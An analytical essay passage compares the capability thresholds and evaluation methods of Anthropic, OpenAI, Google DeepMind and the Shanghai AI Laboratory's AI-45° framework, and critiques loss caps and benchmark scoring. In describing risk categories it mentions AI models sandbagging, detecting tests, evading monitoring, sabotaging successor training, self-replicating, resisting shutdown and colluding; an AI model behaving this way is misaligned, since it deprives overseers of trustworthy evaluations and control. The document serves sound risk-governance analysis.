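The most important problem with using loss to measure capability is that it does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the AI speed-limit idea") gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

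OpenAI's own curve supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models were emerging. If OpenAI had promised to improve safety as fast as its perplexity improved, it would have had very little to do in a period when AI was advancing faster than before.

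Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress would therefore have continued under a cap (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap pushed them to put more effort into later training.

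Kaplan also objects to that shift in effort. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap on loss might therefore slow AI development while making AI less safe.

The remaining drawback is that a developer could easily cheat by altering its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is.

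Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This list is better, but not easy to measure. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The ability to evade monitoring belongs on both the capability and safety axes, because it makes a model more capable and less safe.

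### What a usable line would need

To use the 45° line, evaluators need a capability measure that covers everything a model learns in training, a safety measure that does not rise automatically with capability, and a safety judge that the developer has not trained its model to satisfy. Even then, the capability and safety scores have no common unit. Most benchmarks can rank models but cannot show that one is twice as capable, or twice as safe, as another.

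Expected damage could supply the missing unit. Let D be the damage, in dollars, when a model's safeguards fail once, and p the probability that they fail on any given harmful request. The expected damage per request is p × D. Now define capability and safety as

C = log₁₀ D and S = log₁₀ (1/p)

Then S − C = −log₁₀ (p × D), so if the gap between safety and capability stays the same, the expected damage does too. On these scales, a 45-degree line means that every tenfold increase in possible damage requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Someone still has to decide how much expected damage is tolerable, and that choice determines which of the many parallel 45-degree lines to follow.

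The model in the earlier example let through 1 in 100 harmful requests, each doing $1,000 of damage. By this standard, a successor whose failures each did $1 million of damage could let through no more than 1 in 100,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure, and real attackers would keep inventing methods the testers had not tried. SafeWork-R1 cut failures in the longer jailbreak attacks from about 39 percent to 10 percent, according to its own verifier. This improvement would offset only a fourfold increase in damage per failure.

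The formula also assumes that failures occur at a steady rate that tests can reveal. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would violate that assumption, which is why the ability to evade monitoring matters.

Nobody can estimate D for a general-purpose model as a whole, because the damage from a failure in biology has little to do with the damage from a failure in hacking or fraud. A developer would have to estimate it separately for each danger, and only in rough bands, because the evidence would not support more precise estimates. The result would be a set of dangers, each with a few levels of severity and stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already organize their frameworks in roughly this way.

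## Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies define most of their thresholds by describing a kind of person, a harm that person might want to do, and how much a model would have to help. Only OpenAI gives a general figure for the damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic refers to "catastrophic" harm and Google DeepMind to "severe" harm without giving numbers, although Anthropic compares one class of weapon to COVID-19.

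The legal threshold is much lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

The current RSP, version 3.4, has four thresholds. Anthropic calls them "capability or usage" thresholds, because where people use a model can matter as well as what it can do.

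A model crosses the threshold for **non-novel chemical or biological weapons** if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

**Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. These weapons could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top universities. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model over the threshold would let it design, test and release the weapon without one.

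**Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** This threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. A system crosses it when it could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly made a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if there is no evidence that it is inclined to. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors and tamper with the evidence about their safety. An existing model could therefore cross the threshold if a company gave it more access and responsibility.

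**Automated research and development.** A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests models only on AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. Faster AI research could also bring the other dangers sooner.

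Anthropic will consider the automated research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration", probably because of the automation of AI research.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power. Third, the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

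To explain "double", Anthropic gives an example based on effective scale, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its methods become three times as efficient, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If that is a normal year, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

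Progress of this kind compounds, so if effective scale normally grows by a factor of g each year, progress at r times the normal rate multiplies it by gʳ each year. With g = 9, progress at twice the normal rate multiplies effective scale by 9² = 81 in a year, rather than by 18. Effective scale then doubles about every 1.9 months, compared with about every 3.8 months at the normal rate.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research may not double the rate of progress. To extend the example, suppose AI tools make training methods improve twice as fast, while computing power grows as before. Efficiency then rises 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, and the total scale-up is 3 × 9 = 27. That is only one and a half times the normal rate of progress, because 9^1.5 = 27. Reaching 81 with the same growth in computing power would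 require a 27-fold gain in efficiency, or three years' worth of better methods in one year.

### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Anthropic has changed its thresholds often. Its first policy had one for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt further tests but not automatically require stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, it split the research threshold into a lower level for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating effective scaling. It also added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs.

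Version 3.0 replaced this scheme in February 2026, and Anthropic has since revised two of the four thresholds. On 2 April it changed how it would decide whether a model had crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic said the update was mostly clarification, but acknowledged that it also made some substantive changes to better reflect what the company had meant. In May Anthropic revised the novel weapons threshold to more closely match the threat it was concerned about.

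In its July revision, Anthropic decided that a company has not crossed the automated research threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools.

Anthropic's threshold excludes cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, progress without AI tools might have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, perhaps because computing power had become harder to obtain. If AI tools brought it back up to 9-fold, they would have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since 3² = 9, but progress would be no faster than it used to be. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend might well continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same job faster.

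This is a good reason if the aim is to predict how fast Anthropic's own models will improve. It is weaker if the concern is theft, because the model would do just as much of the research in either case, and a thief with plenty of computing power might not face the slowdown. The July change also narrowed the definition while Anthropic's models were getting closer to meeting it, which is when a company has the most to gain from a narrower one. Anthropic does publish each change and its reasons, so outsiders can judge them.

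### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
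| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and exploits them without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a fivefold speed-up that lasts several months |

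OpenAI's thresholds depend a lot on how it interprets terms such as "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the thresholds in the 2025 version, especially those for cybersecurity.

OpenAI uses the High level for self-improvement differently from the other two High levels, because giving every researcher a good assistant does not directly harm anyone. The level serves as an early milestone, by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level will require.

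At OpenAI's Critical level, a new generation of models would arrive in a fifth of the time. OpenAI's example is that the improvement from o1 to o3 would take about 4 weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the normal rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean a yearly scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000. The two companies measure progress differently, so the conversion is rough, but a company whose AI progress was steadily speeding up would probably reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

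OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. OpenAI might need about 12 weeks to confirm that a pace of one generation every 4 weeks was lasting, and three generations of models would appear in that time. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not specify how to recognize one.

### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify as a Tracked Category, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to the harm, and measurable if OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. "Net new" means that nobody using tools like those available in 2021 could cause the harm at that scale,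 at that cost or with that little expertise.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most debatable, because a danger is no smaller for being hard to test. OpenAI partly makes up for this with five "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level but which it studies and may later promote:

- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.
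- **Sandbagging:** behaving differently in tests than in real use, so that the results mislead.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, for example, or planting weaknesses in the code meant to control the model.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons:** helping someone create such a threat or get access to one.

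OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to this list in 2025. It cited physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, and said it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting. By contrast, OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because it considered the threat better understood and easier to measure. Self-improvement had previously been grouped with long-range autonomy and autonomous replication under "Model Autonomy".

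The first four research categories all involve a model acting without proper human control, so the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment itself. Autonomous replication, one of the red lines in the IDAIS statement, is only a subject of research in the framework. OpenAI's legal document does set three tiers for loss of control. At the middle tier, a model can evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

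### Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

To set a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind works out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities the model would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains five such levels:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) uplift:** the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.
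- **Cyber uplift:** it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with the same result. Google calls this level exploratory.
- **Machine-learning research acceleration:** developers have used it to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past.
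- **Machine-learning research automation:** it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Anthropic's threshold can apply when the company expects an acceleration, but Google's acceleration level applies only after one has happened. Google also doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial". In its automation level, "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI might reach those two points years apart.

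In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though it does not quantify the difference. It has defined two so far. The CBRN level covers models that help the same low- to medium-resourced people enough to create a material risk of smaller attacks. The other covers stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running. A model reaches this level when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra protection, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

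The same update merged misalignment, previously a separate and exploratory area, with machine-learning research. The stealth level now marks the point where misalignment risks may begin, and the two research levels mark the points where they may become severe. Google argues that a model able to do AI research could increase the risk of misalignment, help someone who stole it build more powerful models, and reduce society's ability to keep up.

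The merger makes sense for models that work inside Google, where the greatest danger from a deceptive model is probably that it would corrupt AI research, but it fits other settings less well. A highly deceptive model that was poor at AI research would stay at the Tracked level, even if a government relied on it for important decisions. Anthropic's threshold would cover that model because the threshold is based on access and reliance, not research skill.

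### Biology in the three frameworks

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, which makes biology the easiest field to compare.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training | Make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and use it | None given |
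| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and release a new weapon without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a dangerous new threat, or produce a known or new one automatically | None given |
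| Google, Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks with significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
| Google, Critical | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic's non-novel threshold and OpenAI's High level are similar because both concern people who have some training but could not make a weapon unaided. Google defines users by their resources instead of their expertise, and has no separate level for new weapons or for helping experts. Its two levels differ only in how much harm would follow.

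OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic's thresholds do not single out this case.

The baselines keep a threshold from shifting as models improve. If a company compared each new model with last year's, every model might offer only slightly more help than the one before, and none would ever reach the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind by assuming that generative AI does not exist.

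### No cybersecurity threshold at Anthropic

The frameworks differ much more in which dangers they cover at all.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Research category | Tracked and Critical |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Critical |
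| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical, exploratory |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two Critical levels |
| Misaligned models | One threshold | Research categories | Tracked |

The frameworks differ most strikingly on cybersecurity. A model that could break into many well-defended power grids or hospitals without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level, and almost certainly Google's, but that ability alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's RSP 3.4. Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but also set no threshold for them.

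Other parts of the RSP might cover such a model indirectly. Skill at hacking would make it easier for a misaligned model to commit sabotage, and Anthropic says its automated research threshold could apply to weapons development, though it does not currently test for that. Anthropic also says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and deals with other concerns elsewhere. Its models may therefore still have protections against misuse by hackers, but the RSP does not state in advance how good at hacking a model would have to be before it needed more.

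OpenAI's reasons for tracking cybersecurity apply to Anthropic too. OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass the sandboxes and monitoring around it could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. If that is right, hacking ability is partly a threat to the rest of the framework, and a policy with a threshold for misaligned AI has good reason to include one for hacking.

### How a company decides that a model has reached a threshold

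OpenAI gives the fullest account of its procedure. Before deployment, it runs automated tests on each covered model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Experts designed the biology tests, which cover five stages, from the initial idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

The testers try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They use its most capable settings, the best software tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, because users may find better techniques after release. If OpenAI suspects that a model is holding back, it can replace the measured score with a cautious estimate of what the model can do.

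When the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or studies in a real laboratory. Even then, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how well the tests worked, rather than relying on a score.

Google adds an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff examine how close it is to the Critical level and prepare a response. If they conclude the model is still far away, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the original threshold was badly placed, but it means an alert guarantees only a review.

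To judge how capable a model is at AI research, Google can also look at how much AI is speeding up its own work. This is good evidence because Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does. By contrast, attackers may try harder than any tester to get help with a weapon, so a company has to allow for abilities it failed to find.

Anthropic originally specified its capability tests in advance. In October 2024 it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer of six times the effective computing power because the science was too immature to justify an exact figure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes its reasoning about whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and no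 set test decides the question.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Companies increasingly act when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that it has. OpenAI reports having treated models as over a threshold on this basis, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It did so with a model called Astra in August 2026. On 1 September, it concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

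This rule follows from the kind of quick test that companies can practically run, in which a low score is more informative than a high one. In an invented example, testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is over the threshold. Their test gives a high score to 95 percent of models over the threshold, but also to 60 percent of models under it. A low score reduces the chance that the new model is over the threshold to about 1.4 percent, while a high score raises it only to about 15 percent.

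A company that needs proof of danger would do nothing at 15 percent, while one that needs to rule danger out would add safeguards, and would be right to for a weapon that could kill thousands. But when the second company acts depends heavily on how hard its tests are. As models improve, they pass easy tests long before anyone knows whether they are dangerous, so the safeguards may arrive early. Acting early is a modest burden if it means adding filters and monitoring, but a much greater one if the company has to stop development.

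### Why the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous

Anthropic found that this uncertain zone was much wider than it had expected. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, it said that some models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but its evaluations could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, its main example, models did well enough on quick tests that Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

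Better tests would reduce this ambiguity, but some of it comes from the wording of the thresholds. Two scientists could watch the same laboratory trial and disagree about whether the model had "significantly" helped. The automated research threshold is even harder to apply, because it requires estimating how fast AI would have progressed without AI tools, which nobody can observe. Anthropic says that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

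The ambiguity weakens one of the main arguments for if-then commitments, which is that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree on what should trigger safeguards. If the evidence is unclear, they can still disagree about whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help build agreement about the risks across the industry, but a company that is unsure whether its own model has reached a threshold is poorly placed to persuade competitors to act.

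Version 3 therefore calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, without specifying which tests they should use. This allows for evidence that nobody anticipated, but there is no clear standard to meet. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

OpenAI has begun to add requirements that don't depend on dangerous-capability thresholds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Comparing a new model with an existing one is easier than working out whether the new model could help a novice build a weapon, but it still requires some measure of overall capability.

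OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, goes further. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and is working on a framework to make this a rule. Developers would then have to justify each run even if tests had found no dangerous biology or hacking capabilities in the model.

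## Red and yellow lines in the Shanghai risk framework

The AI-45° law sets a direction for AI development but does not specify when a developer has to act. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI added red and yellow lines for this purpose in their 2025 risk framework. Red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them.

The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red-zone model calls for suspending development, deployment or both. The laboratory applied the method to 18 models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025).

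The laboratory says the AI-45° law guided this work, but the framework does not use the diagonal to define its zones. It assigns a model to a zone based on the threats the model makes possible, regardless of the distance between its capability and safety scores. So in practice, the framework works much like the companies' if-then rules.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The laboratory draws the lines based on the deployment environment (where a model runs), the threat source (who or what could set off the harm) and the enabling capability (which abilities the model would need), together called E-T-C. For example, a model that can write attack code is less dangerous on a service that monitors for abuse than on a criminal's own computers.

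This responds to a weakness in capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they use capability as a proxy for risk, while established risk management expresses risk as the likelihood and severity of harm. E-T-C closes only part of the gap, because it describes the conditions for harm without estimating how likely they are. The companies also consider more than capability. Their biology thresholds specify who the user is, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how much access a system has.

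AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's project page, sorts risks into four domains by threat source:

- **Misuse:** a malicious person exploits the model.
- **Loss of control:** the model itself tends to undermine human control.
- **Accidents:** an operator makes a mistake, or the model misjudges a situation, in a setting such as critical infrastructure.
- **Systemic risks:** the technology spreads faster than institutions can adapt to it.

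The laboratory tests for seven dangers in these domains: cyber offense, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. None of them belongs to the accident domain.

### Cyber offense, from scenario to zone

The laboratory's scenarios for cyber offense include criminals working from anonymous rented servers, someone controlling a network of more than 50 hijacked machines, and a state running a secret operation using software flaws that nobody else knows about. The attackers range from people who want to automate cheap attacks to state-sponsored groups. In each case a model could help a human attacker, which the laboratory calls uplift, or carry out the attack itself, which it calls autonomy.

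The laboratory tested for uplift with CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level contests. In these challenges, a contestant breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model controlled a Linux computer with hacking tools and internet access, and had one run at each challenge, with up to 30 messages and three guesses at the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40 challenges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini solved nine each. Most of the challenges that models solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, though one had taken 132 minutes. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved seven challenges with step-by-step reasoning switched on and two with it off.

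The laboratory built its own benchmark for autonomy, PACEbench, with 15 scenarios. Nine involved a single known flaw, three involved networks of several machines, and two put the target behind a firewall. The other required a chain of attacks, in which breaking into one network made it possible to reach the next.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 41.7 out of 100, while the best open model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 13.3. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one. Three models broke into the first machine in the chain, but none got any further.

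Based on these results, the laboratory placed all 18 models in the green zone for cyber offense. Their failures in the chained attack are fairly good evidence that they could not run a whole operation alone. The evidence on uplift to human attackers is much weaker, because none took part. A model that gets stuck halfway through an attack might still save a skilled person days of work.

### The zones in July 2025

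No model crossed a red line in any area. The table shows where the models fell.

| Area | What the laboratory tested | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Capture-the-flag challenges and autonomous attacks | Green for all |
| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge, and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and other models in conversation | Yellow for most |
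| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | Green for all |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
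| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | None assigned |

In biology and chemistry, the laboratory had the same problem as Anthropic. Its tests gave reason for concern but were not conclusive, and it said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modeling.

The laboratory's test for uncontrolled AI research checked for deceptive behavior during development, so a model with a green result could still be able to automate most of a company's research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set their research thresholds by how much of the work AI can do, or how much it speeds that work up.

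The laboratory also observed that safety scores for cyber offense, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models. Under the AI-45° law this is a move in the wrong direction, but a model with declining scores is still suitable for routine deployment if it remains in the green zone. Only the zones come with instructions for developers.

### What changed with newer models

The laboratory has since updated both the tests and the framework. Version 1.5 of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 15 February 2026), tests 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It updates five of the seven areas, omitting collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry. Its overview table no longer gives zones, so it is hard to tell whether any area would have changed color.

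The cyber scores are not much help for comparing newer models with older ones. According to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's summary of the update, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led PACEbench with 33.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.2 with 28.0. Both scores are below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier 41.7 because the laboratory had changed the benchmark, not because the models had become worse at hacking. It had expanded the benchmark from 15 scenarios to 32, and it also seems to have changed the weights of the four groups of scenarios. The original weights were 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent, whereas the newer results fit weights of about 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent. As before, no model completed a full chain of attacks.

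In tests by Liu and colleagues, the newer models succeeded in between 82.2 and 98.8 percent of their attempts to persuade other models. Any shift in the intended direction, however small, counted as a success. High scores are a reason to study the danger more closely, but they do not show that a model could swing an election. The laboratory also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the opinion shifts by up to 62 percent. This training protects AI systems that talk to other AI systems, but it does not protect human voters.

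Work in the other updated areas showed that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its additional training data was flawed. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them about safety helped only superficially. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interacting with other agents did not seem to make the tested agents less safe.

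*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a separate Concordia AI platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers for risks in cyber offense, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

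Those indices are different from the framework's zones, but they are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Liu and colleagues stopped testing on 31 January 2026, so their finding that models cannot carry out long attacks describes an earlier generation and should not reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

Even in July 2025, the laboratory had not tested the strongest models available. It tested o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the more powerful o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim in the report's abstract that "all recent frontier AI models" stayed below the red lines is therefore too broad.

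### A safety score that is hacking ability upside down

The laboratory plotted its cyber results on the same axes as the AI-45° paper. For the capture-the-flag test, it calculated safety as

safety = 1 − share of challenges solved

DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 percent of the challenges, so its safety score was 0.75. A model too weak to solve any of them scored a perfect 1.

On this graph, more capable models were less safe, and the laboratory inferred that there may be an inherent trade-off between capability and safety. But this result was almost inevitable, because solving these challenges takes reasoning, coding and knowledge of computer security, all of which also count toward the capability score. The "safety" axis is mostly an inverted capability score. A developer could improve it by making the model worse at hacking or more likely to refuse, but better monitoring of customers or protection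 against theft would not change it.

The capability axis has a different problem, because each model's score depends on which other models are in the test. For every benchmark, the laboratory calculated

normalized score = (model's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

and then combined the results, with general abilities and knowledge of the particular field each making up half. On one coding test the scores ran from 72.0 to 98.2, and GPT-4o's 93.9 became 0.84. Without the weakest model in the group, the lowest score would have been 78.7 and GPT-4o would have received 0.78, with no change in its ability.

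The laboratory reported that models with capability scores below 0.4 posed almost no risk in the capture-the-flag test. But 0.4 has no fixed meaning outside this group of 18 models, so a developer could not use it as a threshold for a new model.

PACEbench has few scenarios, so small differences in its scores mean little. The two firewall scenarios made up 30 percent of the original score. If the two had equal weight, getting past the badly configured firewall added 15 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 scored on the whole benchmark.

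### Models that recognize a test

The instructions in the capture-the-flag experiment told each model that it was a top player facing a challenge, so the test was not hidden. The PACEbench instructions described each model as a specialist in security testing.

Presenting the test as a game is a sensible way to measure ability, since a model is less likely to refuse to play a game than to help with a crime. But such a test cannot show whether the model would help with a real attack, and a model that hides its skill during tests would be able to detect this one easily. The laboratory tested separately for deliberate underperformance, and some reasoning models fell in the yellow zone for deception and scheming. A natural next step would be to treat those models' low scores on other tests with more suspicion, as OpenAI does when it replaces a doubtful score with a cautious estimate.

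The laboratory also made less effort than OpenAI to bring out a model's full ability. It tested the companies' closed models through their public interfaces, with the usual refusals in place, whereas OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse. The 30-message limit ended many attempts early. The results are therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion to the Shanghai framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), covering models whose weights anyone can download. It acknowledges that frontier models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It recommends testing again whenever a model's data, training methods, tools or form of release change significantly. Retesting is good practice but does not help much if the model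 can recognize the test each time.

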